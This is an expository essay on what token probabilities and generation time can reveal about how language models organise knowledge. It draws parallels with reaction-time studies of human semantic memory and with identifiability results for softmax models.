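# Inferring how language models organise knowledge from token probabilities and generation time

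## The question and the basic measurements

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The companies that run the largest models keep the internal numbers private, so an outside user can observe only the words in the answer, the time it took and sometimes the probabilities of those words. Psychologists faced a similar limit with human memory, and they drew conclusions about its organisation from what people answered and how quickly. Researchers now try the same approach on language models. How much they can infer depends on how a model produces its outputs.

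A language model may give "bird" a high probability after "A robin is a" and a somewhat lower one after "A penguin is a". Similarly, people rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, and they are faster to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category. This similarity suggests, but does not establish, that the model stores birds as people seem to, with robins near the centre of the category and penguins at the edge.

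Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, ran this test on 565 items from ten categories, including birds, tools and furniture. For each item, they compared the probability of the category word with typicality ratings that 209 English speakers gave in a 1975 study. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A follow-up with more models, *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023), found the correlation within nearly all categories, but its strength varied greatly between them.

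The pattern is real but modest. Misra and colleagues also tested a much simpler program that only counts how often sequences of up to five words occur in Wikipedia. Its correlation was the weakest, but close to those of several smaller neural models. "A robin is a bird" is five words long, so the program can count the whole sentence. It therefore reproduces part of the effect without representing the centre or edge of a category.

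### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design's parts in detail. The prompt "A robin is a" passes through these parts as follows.

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A common word is often one token, while a rarer word may become several. The model RoBERTa, for example, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". After "ostr", the token "ich" is so probable that it distorts any score for the whole word, which is one reason why Misra and colleagues measured the probability of the category given the animal and not the reverse.
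2. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight models that Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied in *From Associations to Activations*, each vector holds 4,096 numbers.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model. Each layer has two parts. An attention block copies information from earlier positions to later ones, which is how the vector at the final "a" comes to depend on "robin". A feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector that is already there. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state.
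4. At the last position, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, the unembedding, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, its logit. A vocabulary may have 50,000 entries or more, so one prompt yields that many logits.
5. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
6. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one, and appends it to the text. The whole procedure then runs again for the next token.

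If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the softmax gives its probability as

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Many studies report surprisal instead, the negative logarithm of the probability:

$$s_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal contains the same information as probability, but it spreads out the small values, where most tokens lie.

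Suppose a model had a vocabulary of only three tokens. The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a | bird | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| | fish | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 3.13 |
| | tool | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 4.57 |
| A penguin is a | bird | 3 | 20.09 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| | fish | 2 | 7.39 | 0.26 | 1.95 |
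| | tool | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 4.83 |

The probability of "bird" falls from 0.84 to 0.71 and its surprisal doubles, even though its logit is 3 in both cases. The whole change comes from "fish", which has a higher logit after "penguin" and so takes a larger share of the total probability of 1. A lower probability for "bird" after "penguin" may therefore reflect a stronger competing word rather than a weaker link between penguins and birds in the model.

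Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing two tokens directly. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, subtract the log probability of an incorrect answer from that of the correct one. The softmax denominator cancels in the subtraction, so with natural logarithms the result is the difference between the two logits. In the table, "bird" scores 3 higher than "tool" after both prompts, but it scores 2 higher than "fish" after "robin" and only 1 higher after "penguin". Whether the two animals differ on this measure therefore depends on the comparison word.

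### Why the arithmetic hardly varies

A person may answer one question immediately and another only after searching memory for several seconds. An ordinary transformer has no equivalent of this longer search when it produces a single token, because each forward pass (one run through all the layers) performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the words are.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give an approximate count of operations per token:

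$$C \approx 2N + 2 \, n_{\text{layer}} \, n_{\text{ctx}} \, d$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the numbers set by training, excluding those used to look up tokens), $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in the context and $d$ is the length of a hidden state. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The second term covers each token's attention to the others. Recent work, such as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), still counts this way.

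A model with 48 layers and hidden states of length 1,600 has about 1.47 billion such parameters, so the first term comes to about 2.9 billion operations. The second term adds a negligible 600,000 or so with a context of four tokens, and about 157 million, or 5 per cent of the first term, with 1,024 tokens. The unembedding takes further operations, but their number is also the same for every token. The formula does not depend on what the text means, so if "robin" and "penguin" are one token each, the two prompts take the same number of operations.

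Many large models use mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks. According to *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), this changes which parameters process a token but keeps the total amount of computation constant. The design proposed in that paper lets tokens skip layers, and other researchers have built models that stop early on some tokens, so computation per token is not constant in every model. The number of tokens also varies between answers, most of all in models that write out reasoning tokens before they answer.

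One prompt can be harder for a model than another even though both require the same amount of arithmetic. Hu and colleagues point out that the correct answer may already lead in the early layers for one prompt and only in the late layers for another. The model runs all its layers in either case, so this difference doesn't affect how long the token takes. Although a slow answer from a person naturally suggests a long search, the time an ordinary transformer takes to produce a single token gives no basis for that inference.

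### Presence, arrangement and use

Statements such as "the model knows that penguins are atypical birds" combine three different claims: that the model contains certain information, that the information is arranged in a certain way, and that the model uses it to produce an answer. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) draws related distinctions when he sets conditions for calling an internal state a representation, and his example of a street map of Toronto helps illustrate them.

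Presence is the weakest claim. An internal state carries information about a property if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. Information theory measures the reduction as

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, its average surprisal, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains once $Y$ is known. Almost everything carries information about a great many things. The map carries information about the streets of Toronto, but also about the ink that the printer had in stock, which plays no part when someone navigates with it.

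A property can be readable from a neural network that did not need it for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal vectors. The probes told past from present with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was about the same, at 80 to 83 per cent, for networks trained on ordinary data. Much of the tense information seems to have come from ready-made word vectors, since accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63 per cent in networks that started from random ones. These were older networks, not transformers, but the logical point still applies. *Language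 Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that a powerful probe may work out the property from surface cues by itself.

Arrangement, or representation structure, is how items relate to one another. Schiekiera and colleagues define it through similarity. They take the hidden state for each of 5,000 nouns and compute the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is near 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. For example, the arrangement includes whether the vectors for "robin" and "canary" are closer together than those for "robin" and "penguin". Hidden states can contain information about a category without being grouped by it. The logit for "bird" depends on the hidden state only through its product with a single unembedding vector, so each bird's hidden state could give "bird" a high logit even if the birds were scattered among tools and vegetables.

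The claim that a model uses the information in an internal state is a causal one. For Yetman, the model's behaviour must depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content. A map can soak up spilled milk, but its information about the streets plays no part in that. The natural test is to alter the state and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If a researcher removes whatever supposedly marks a robin as a bird and "bird" remains just as probable, the case that the model uses that information is weak.

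He also asks for robustness, meaning that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. High token probabilities can mislead on this point. *What BERT is not* (2019) tests BERT, an early transformer that fills in a missing word. For simple sentences such as "A robin is a", BERT always gave the true category a higher probability than a false one. When the sentences were negated, as in "A robin is not a", it still favoured the category that fits the animal, so it never gave the true completion the higher probability. The larger version's top three predictions for "A robin is not a" included "robin" and "bird". BERT is far behind today's models, which may not fail in the same way. But without the negated sentences, its perfect score on the affirmative ones would have looked like knowledge of categories.

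The difference between robins and penguins shows fairly little about these three claims. It is evidence that the model's output varies with something related to typicality, which bears on presence. It does not establish how hidden states are arranged, since even word counts produce part of the pattern, and it does not test use, which would require an intervention. The value of other evidence, from response times to direct changes in a model's activity, also depends on which of the three claims it supports.

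### Who can observe which signal

Users of a chat product normally see only text, but they can still get rough estimates of token probabilities. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token comes back. With up to 16 samples per prompt, the estimates ranked text in much the same order as the true probabilities did. Individual estimates from 16 samples are imprecise. The estimate for a token with probability 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.11, and a token with probability 0.01 would not appear at all 85 per cent of the time.

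Some companies return probabilities to developers who call a model from their own programs, though usually only for the few most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and found that 164 of the 710 model endpoints that answered (23 per cent) returned log probabilities. Access seems to be shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that Google withdrew log probabilities from its Gemini models with version 3.0 Pro and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

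Generation time is the easiest signal to collect after the output itself, because anyone with a clock can measure it, even users who see only the text. The measured time includes delays from the network connection and the provider's servers as well as the model's computation.

If a model has open weights, meaning its developer has published its parameters, a researcher can run it, read every logit and hidden state, and change a hidden state partway through a computation. The open models that Hu and colleagues examined ranged from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Only the developer can change the hidden states of a closed model, so outsiders who want to show that it uses some piece of information have to argue from its outputs.

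## How response times were used to study human memory

Psychologists have long inferred hidden mechanisms from outputs. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed a way to time a mental step that nobody can observe. The experimenter times people on two tasks that differ only in that step and subtracts one time from the other.

### Subtraction and additive factors

In Donders's simplest task, a person makes the same response to every signal. In a harder task, the person has to tell several signals apart and give a different response to each. If the harder task contains everything in the simple one plus discrimination and choice, then

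$$T_{\text{discrimination and choice}} = T_{\text{choice task}} - T_{\text{simple task}}$$

Donders added a third task, in which the person responds to one signal and ignores the others. He argued that this task requires discrimination between signals but no choice between responses, so a further subtraction gives separate times for discrimination and choice.

The method depends on an assumption that psychologists call pure insertion, which is that adding a step leaves all the other steps unchanged. This is hard to guarantee. Someone who knows that only one response is possible can prepare the finger movement in advance, so the two tasks may differ in preparation as well as in choice. If they do, subtracting one response time from the other no longer gives the duration of a single step.

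In 1966 the American psychologist Saul Sternberg got around this problem by changing how many times people had to repeat a step instead of adding a new one. His participants memorised between one and six digits. They then saw a test digit and indicated whether it belonged to the set. The mean response time in milliseconds rose with the number of digits, $n$, in almost a straight line:

$$T \approx 397 + 38n$$

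The 397 ms covers everything that happens once per trial, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand. Sternberg interpreted the 38 ms as the time to compare the test digit with one memorised digit, a rate of about 26 digits per second. Surprisingly, the slope was about the same for "yes" and "no" answers. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would check only $(n+1)/2$ digits on average before a "yes", and the slope for "yes" would be half that for "no". Sternberg therefore concluded that people check the whole set even after finding a match.

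This inference assumes that each comparison takes the same time however many digits are in memory. Response times could also rise in a straight line if people compared all the digits at once, but more slowly when there were more of them. Mathematical psychologists later proved that very different mechanisms can produce the same response times.

In Sternberg's additive-factors method, published in 1969, the experimenter varies two things that should each slow people down, such as the number of memorised digits and the clarity of the test digit, and checks whether the two delays add up. The experimenter doesn't have to remove or repeat a step. The first row of the table below follows from Sternberg's equation, and the other two are invented.

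| Test digit | 1 digit in memory (ms) | 4 digits in memory (ms) | Cost of 3 more digits (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 435 | 549 | 114 |
| Blurred, delays add up | 505 | 619 | 114 |
| Blurred, delays interact | 505 | 700 | 195 |

In the second row, blurring adds 70 ms whatever the size of the set, which suggests that people clean up the image in one stage and then search memory in another. In the third row, blurring also slows each comparison, so blurring and set size seem to affect at least one of the same stages. The method assumes that one stage finishes before the next begins, and that a slow stage passes on the same result as a fast one. If the search can start on a half-processed image, the pattern of delays no longer shows where one stage ends and the next begins.

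### A hierarchy of canaries, birds and animals

Sternberg tested memory for digits that participants had learned seconds earlier. In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian published an experiment on how people store general knowledge. Their hypothesis came from Quillian's work in computing. *Semantic Memory* (Quillian, 1966) set out a model of memory for a computer, and Quillian later built a program meant to understand text. Because storage space was scarce, he stored each fact only once, at the most general level where it holds.

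Baylor University's teaching manual *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* describes a network in which each concept is a node. "Canary" has a link to "bird", and "bird" has a link to "animal". The canary node holds the fact that canaries sing, the bird node holds the fact that birds fly, and the animal node holds the fact that animals have skin. Exceptions are stored with the animal they apply to, so the ostrich node holds the fact that ostriches can't fly. Collins and Quillian called this arrangement cognitive economy.

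The search starts at the subject of the sentence and moves up one level at a time until it reaches the property. "A canary can sing" needs no moves, "A canary can fly" needs one and "A canary has skin" needs two. If each move takes time, people should confirm the first sentence fastest and the third slowest.

Participants read sentences like these, mixed with false ones, and pressed one button for true and another for false. For true sentences about properties, mean response times were about 1,310 ms when the sentence required no move up the hierarchy, 1,380 ms for one move and 1,470 ms for two. Times for sentences about categories, such as "A canary is a bird" and "A canary is an animal", also rose with distance. Baylor University gives the increase as about 75 ms per level for both kinds of sentence. Collins and Quillian interpreted this as the time needed to move up one link, and they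 took the regular increase as evidence that people store knowledge in such a hierarchy.

They drew no similar conclusion from the false sentences. A person can reject "A shark plays basketball" because sharks have no arms or because there are no courts in the sea, so the hierarchy doesn't definitely predict how long the person will take.

The inference again depends on subtracting response times, which requires the sentences to differ only in the number of links. But "can sing" and "has skin" are also different words about different facts, and people rarely have reason to mention that a canary has skin.

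### Frequency and typicality

Carol Conrad tested this last point in 1972. She asked people to describe nouns such as "canary", "bird" and "animal" and counted how often they mentioned each property. The properties that Collins and Quillian had placed close to a noun were generally the ones people mentioned most often for it. The extra time for "A canary has skin" could therefore come from a weak association between canaries and skin rather than from searching a hierarchy. When Conrad varied frequency and distance in the hierarchy separately, frequency had a clear effect on response times and distance had little.

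Later studies of categories supported the same conclusion. People verify a sentence faster when its subject and predicate are closely related, but relatedness usually correlates with production frequency, which is how often people give one word when prompted with the other. In studies that separated the two, production frequency predicted response time better than relatedness did.

Typicality was a second difficulty. People confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "A chicken is a bird" (Langston, *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*), although each animal is one link away from "bird". A hierarchy in which all links take equally long to cross cannot explain this difference. In 1973, Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found a result that was even harder to explain. According to a summary by Cedrus, a maker of laboratory software, people were faster to confirm that a dog is an animal than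 that it is a mammal, even though "mammal" should lie between "dog" and "animal" in the hierarchy.

Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed in 1974 that people store each concept as a set of features, not as part of a hierarchy. In their model, a person judging a sentence first makes a quick overall comparison of the two concepts' features and answers at once if they are very similar or very different. Otherwise, the person also checks the defining features, which takes longer. People therefore quickly accept sentences about typical members of a category and quickly reject absurd sentences, but they are slow to reject "A whale is a fish" because whales and fish have so much in common.

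Collins and Elizabeth Loftus replied in 1975 with a more flexible network. In their theory, reading a word activates its node, and the activation spreads along links to related nodes, weakening as it goes. A person can answer once activation from the two concepts in a sentence meets. Links also differ in strength. A strong link from "robin" to "bird" and a weak one from "chicken" to "bird" would explain typicality, and a direct link from "dog" to "animal" would explain the reversal.

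That flexibility made the theory harder to test. If the links can take whatever strengths the response times require, the times no longer support one arrangement over another. Testing the theory requires either an independent measure of link strength, such as Conrad's counts, or a prediction that doesn't depend on the particular strengths. Anderson (1983) makes such a prediction in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*. He argues that retrieval time depends on how active a memory is, and that people take longer to retrieve a fact about a concept when the concept has more links. Experimenters can test this by teaching people more facts about some concepts than others.

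### Tests with invented categories

Ordinary knowledge is poorly suited to testing for a hierarchy, because experimenters don't control what people have already learned. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, point out that an enthusiast may have memorised that killer whales breathe air, whereas few people would have memorised this about robins. The enthusiast can retrieve the answer about whales directly, but most people have to infer the answer about robins. People may also form categories of their own, such as four-legged mammals, that change the distances between concepts without the experimenter's knowledge.

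Murphy and his co-authors therefore taught people new material with a known structure. In the first experiment, participants studied coloured rectangles whose features formed a hidden hierarchy, and then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". The second experiment used nested categories of artificial bugs, and the third used a tree of new categories. Response times did not follow the pattern that Collins and Quillian's theory predicts in any of these three experiments. The pattern appeared only in the fourth, in which participants learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names.

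The fourth experiment shows that response times can reveal a hierarchy when people use one, but the first three show that people seldom do, even under conditions chosen to encourage it. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store facts in a hierarchy and infer from it, but find this difficult and avoid it whenever they can. They acknowledge that people may handle newly learned material differently from familiar concepts.

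Other evidence suggests that no single process explains all verification times. *Retrieval Time from Semantic Memory* (Okabayashi and Amemiya, 1993) repeated Collins and Quillian's comparison in Japan and supported most of the proposed network, but not all of it. Murphy and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Hampton in which production frequency and typicality had separate effects on categorisation times. A priming task removed the effect of frequency, while changing the difficulty of the task altered the effect of typicality. The two variables therefore probably act through different processes, perhaps stored associations for frequency and a comparison of features for typicality.

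### Semantic priming

In sentence verification, the near and far conditions must contain different words, a weakness that better sentences can't fully remove. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, used the same words in both conditions. They showed 12 high school students two strings of letters, one above the other. The students pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were strongly associated, such as BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The experimenters made the unassociated pairs by swapping the second words, as in BREAD and DOCTOR or NURSE and BUTTER.

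The students took 855 ms on average to accept associated pairs and 940 ms to accept unassociated ones. Eleven of the 12 showed a difference of more than 30 ms. In a second experiment, 12 other students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind, both words or both non-words. They took 1,055 ms for associated pairs and 1,172 ms for unassociated ones. The same words appeared in both conditions, so their frequency and length cannot explain the difference, which leaves the relation between the two words as the explanation. The effect of an earlier word on the response to a related one is called semantic priming.

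Meyer and Schvaneveldt also applied Donders's method to their data. Students took 904 ms to answer "no" when the top string was a non-word, which they could do without reading further, and 1,087 ms when only the bottom string was a non-word. If people read from top to bottom and stop at the first non-word, the 183 ms difference is the time needed to decide that the top string is a word. This estimate is less reliable than the priming effect. Students wrongly accepted 27.6 per cent of the pairs in which only the bottom string was a non-word, so they apparently did not always read both strings.

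The task did not require people to think about meaning, yet their response times depended on whether the words were related in meaning. Meyer and Schvaneveldt considered several explanations. Reading one word might send activation to nearby words in memory. Memory might instead work like a magnetic tape, which is read one place at a time and takes longer to reach more distant places. People might also compare the two meanings even though they don't need to. Meyer and Schvaneveldt said that their data did not directly test the first explanation against the second. Under both, related words are close together in memory, but the process that takes time is different in each.

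### Automatic and expected priming

Half of the word pairs in Meyer and Schvaneveldt's experiments were associated, so a student who saw BREAD had some reason to expect BUTTER. Priming could therefore have come from deliberate guessing rather than from how memory is arranged. According to Koriat (1981), theories of the time commonly assumed a distinction between automatic and attentional processes. Automatic activation should start quickly and without intention, whereas an expectation takes time to form and should slow people down when it is wrong.

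In 1977, James Neely separated the effects of long-standing associations from those of expectation by setting them against each other. Participants saw a word, the prime, and then had to decide whether a second string of letters, the target, was a word. Neely varied the interval between the two and told participants to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the prime BODY. With an interval of 250 ms, BODY sped up responses to associated words such as "heart", which participants had no reason to expect, but not to "door". With an interval of 2,000 ms, responses followed the instructions instead, and were faster to "door" and slower to "heart" than after a neutral prime.

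Experimenters who want to study stored associations have since tended to use short intervals and few related pairs. In a thesis on spreading activation, Sungaila gives 200 to 300 ms as the range of so-called automatic processes. Even with these precautions, people can notice after reading a target that it is related to the prime. Because non-words are related to nothing, this is a good clue that the target is a word.

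### The controls that became standard

Meyer and Schvaneveldt's 1971 experiment used most of the controls that later researchers came to expect. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, and long words may take longer to read, so experimenters match the conditions on word frequency and length or, as Meyer and Schvaneveldt did, use the same words in both. People also speed up as they get used to a task, so the students completed 48 practice trials. They never saw the same string twice, and the experimenters balanced the types of pair across blocks so that practice could not favour one condition.

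People can answer faster by accepting more mistakes. Because of this speed-accuracy trade-off, a difference in response time may reflect a difference in caution. Meyer and Schvaneveldt paid the students \$3 at the start of the first experiment and deducted money for slow responses and errors. The error rates were 6.3 per cent for associated pairs and 8.7 per cent for unassociated ones. The students answered the associated pairs 85 ms faster and at least as accurately, so haste does not explain the priming effect.

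Their statistical tests covered variation between students but not between words. A result can hold for nearly every participant and still depend on a few unusual word pairs. Herbert Clark made this criticism of language research in general in 1973, and researchers now commonly fit a model that includes both kinds of variation:

$$T_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_i + w_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

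Here $T_{ij}$ is the time that person $i$ takes on item $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the prime is related and 0 if not. The term $u_i$ accounts for how fast person $i$ generally is, $w_j$ for how fast people generally respond to item $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for everything else. The priming effect is $\beta_1$. Fuller versions of the model also let this effect differ between people and between items.

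Studies with larger samples have found that priming effects for individual word pairs are unreliable, even with these controls. In 2013, Keith Hutchison and colleagues published data from 768 people and 1,661 target words, enough to compare priming between individual pairs. In 2018, Tom Heyman and colleagues tested whether a pair's priming effect stays the same when researchers measure it again, and found very low reliability in both new data and three published data sets. Average priming across many pairs is well established, but a larger effect for one pair than for another is weak evidence that its words are closer together in memory.

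## What outputs can determine in theory

Noise limits what response times can show about individual word pairs, but more data can reduce this noise. A second limit would remain even with perfect data, because two different mechanisms can give the same answers in the same time. Psychologists analysed this problem in the 1970s. It can be stated more exactly in mathematical terms for language models, because the last step of their computation is known.

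### The same behaviour from different representations

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what people store when they picture an object. Some thought a mental image is something like a picture, an array of points, while others thought it consists of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

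A representation has no effect on behaviour until some process acts on it, so an experiment always tests the two together. Anderson divided the processes into three. Encoding, $E$, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, $T$, turns one representation into another, and decoding, $D$, turns the last one into a response. Now take a rival theory with different representations, and let $m$ be a one-to-one map from the first theory's representations to the rival's. The rival can use these processes, where the rightmost operation comes first:

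$$E^* = mE, \qquad T^* = mTm^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Dm^{-1}$$

When the three run in sequence, each $m^{-1}$ cancels an $m$ and only $DTE$ remains. The rival theory therefore predicts the same response as the original to every stimulus. It also has one step for each step of the original, so it predicts the same response times if matching steps take equally long. This may require the rival to carry out $m^{-1}$, $T$ and $m$ together as fast as the original carries out $T$ alone. Anderson thought nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

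Anderson's example was a 1973 experiment in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. They took longer when the tilt was greater, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. A picture theory can explain this with a grid of filled and empty squares that rotates in small steps until the letter is upright. A propositional theory can explain it with a list of statements about the letter's lines and their angles, with the angles changing slightly at each step. Both need more steps for a greater tilt. Anderson argued that changing the angles gradually is no more arbitrary than rotating the picture gradually.

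### Serial and parallel comparison

Anderson mentioned the similar problem of determining whether people process several items one after another (serially) or all at once (in parallel), which the psychologist James Townsend had analysed in 1974. Sternberg's memory experiment shows how the two can produce identical times. Sternberg explained the extra 38 ms per digit as the time for one more comparison in a serial search.

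Suppose instead that people compare all the digits at once, dividing a fixed capacity equally among the unfinished comparisons. Suppose also that comparison times are exponentially distributed, so a comparison's chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has already run. With four digits, each comparison gets a quarter of the capacity and would take 152 ms on average at that rate. But the first of the four to finish takes only 38 ms on average. The remaining three then get a third of the capacity each, and the next one finishes after another 38 ms on average.

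In general, if $n$ comparisons are unfinished and each finishes at a rate of $v/n$, the rate at which one of them finishes is

$$n \times \frac{v}{n} = v$$

whatever $n$ is. All four comparisons together take 152 ms on average, as long as four serial comparisons of 38 ms. If the serial comparison times are exponential too, the two mechanisms produce the same full distribution of response times as well as the same mean. More trials of the same experiment would not tell them apart.

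A different experiment might. Townsend, in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argued that many studies claiming to settle the issue relied on weak designs, and that better methods can and should distinguish the two. One design that psychologists now use gives people two items and makes each of them easy or hard independently. The researcher then calculates a contrast between the mean response times:

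$$M_{\text{both hard}} - M_{\text{only first hard}} - M_{\text{only second hard}} + M_{\text{both easy}}$$

The table below assumes, for illustration, that an easy item always takes 50 ms and a hard one 100 ms.

| Process | Both easy (ms) | One hard (ms) | Both hard (ms) | Contrast (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both items | 100 | 150 | 200 | 0 |
| Parallel, until both finish | 50 | 100 | 100 | −50 |
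| Parallel, until one finishes | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The contrast separates the three processes only if each change in difficulty affects just its own item and the two comparisons run independently. The parallel search with shared capacity breaks the second assumption, since each comparison speeds up when another finishes.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusion and that differences in representation can qualitatively change performance. The assumptions he rejected included the existence of an invertible function between the corresponding states of rival theories, which the proof requires. If one theory's representation contains the exact angle of a letter and another's contains only whether the letter is tilted, no function can recover the angle from the second representation,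 and an experiment that requires the angle can distinguish the theories.

Anderson accepted that physiological data could settle the question, but he thought the data of his time were too indirect. Damage to the right half of the brain, for example, tends to affect spatial tasks more than verbal ones. This does not show that the right half stores pictures, because it might store propositions about what people see or just contain the processes for spatial tasks.

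Anderson also considered simplicity and efficiency. A single abstract code is simpler because one set of laws can cover both words and images, but separate codes for visual, verbal and abstract information are more efficient. He compared the separate codes to the programming language LISP, which began with only lists and later gained arrays and text strings because lists were slow for some tasks. He thought that such considerations might show how many kinds of representation people have, but not what those representations are like.

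Researchers can partly overcome both obstacles with language models. They can record every hidden state of an open-weight model, although methods for interpreting those states may have their own uniqueness problems. They also know the decoding process. Anderson's argument assumes that a rival theory can include any decoding process that suits its representations, but a standard transformer always uses the unembedding and the softmax, which greatly restricts the alternatives.

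### What exact probabilities determine

The logit of token $y$ after the text $x$ is $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, where $f(x)$ is the final hidden state after $x$ and $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of $y$. The token's probability $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}$.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models of this form, which include GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers. It examines identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs uniquely determine its internal quantities. Earlier researchers had proved that exact probabilities determine the final hidden states up to an invertible linear map.

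The proof is short. Suppose that two models give every token the same probability after every text. Take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the value for some reference token $y_0$. The softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x) \cdot \big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big)$$

where a prime marks the second model. If hidden states have length $d$, choose $d$ tokens and put their difference vectors into the columns of a matrix, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if $L$ has an inverse,

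$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top$$

The same matrix $A$ maps the second model's final hidden states to the first model's for every text. It may rotate, stretch or slant the whole space. The inverse transpose of $A$ maps the differences between the second model's unembedding vectors to those of the first, so the two changes cancel in every logit difference.

The theorem's diversity condition requires the model to have $d$ tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It also requires $d$ texts whose hidden states are linearly independent after a reference state is subtracted. Otherwise the vectors would leave part of the space unused, and the outputs would carry no information about that part. Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens but hidden states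 with far fewer dimensions.

### Why probabilities do not fix similarity

The invented logits for "A robin is a" and "A penguin is a" in the first section can come from hidden states with only two numbers. Let the robin state be $(1,0)$ and the penguin state be $(0,1)$. A second model results from multiplying both states by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the unembedding vectors by the inverse transpose of $A$, which turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, b - a)$.

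| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| State after "A robin is a" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| State after "A penguin is a" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Unembedding of "bird" | (3, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Unembedding of "fish" | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Unembedding of "tool" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cosine between the two states | 0 | 0.71 |

Both models give "bird", "fish" and "tool" logits of 3, 1 and 0 after "robin", and 3, 2 and 0 after "penguin". Their probabilities are therefore identical, but the cosine between the "robin" and "penguin" states is 0 in the first model and 0.71 in the second. Changing the upper right entry of $A$ to 10 would raise the cosine above 0.99, and changing it to −10 would lower the cosine below −0.99. Probabilities alone therefore do not determine cosine similarity, which Schiekiera and colleagues use to define representation structure.

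A linear map preserves some properties. States on a straight line stay on a straight line, and equal differences between pairs of states stay equal. A linear probe, which reads a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, can work equally well on both models, because changing its weights can compensate for $A$. So exact probabilities determine which properties a linear probe could read from the final hidden state, but not which states are close together.

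One way to justify cosine similarity is to add an assumption about how networks learn. Nielsen and colleagues describe an argument by Simon Kornblith and others that a good similarity measure should ignore rotations but not stretching, partly because the relative size of activations matters for the task. Rotations leave cosines unchanged. The argument may be a good reason to treat models with different cosines as different, but it doesn't help an outsider work out the cosines from the probabilities.

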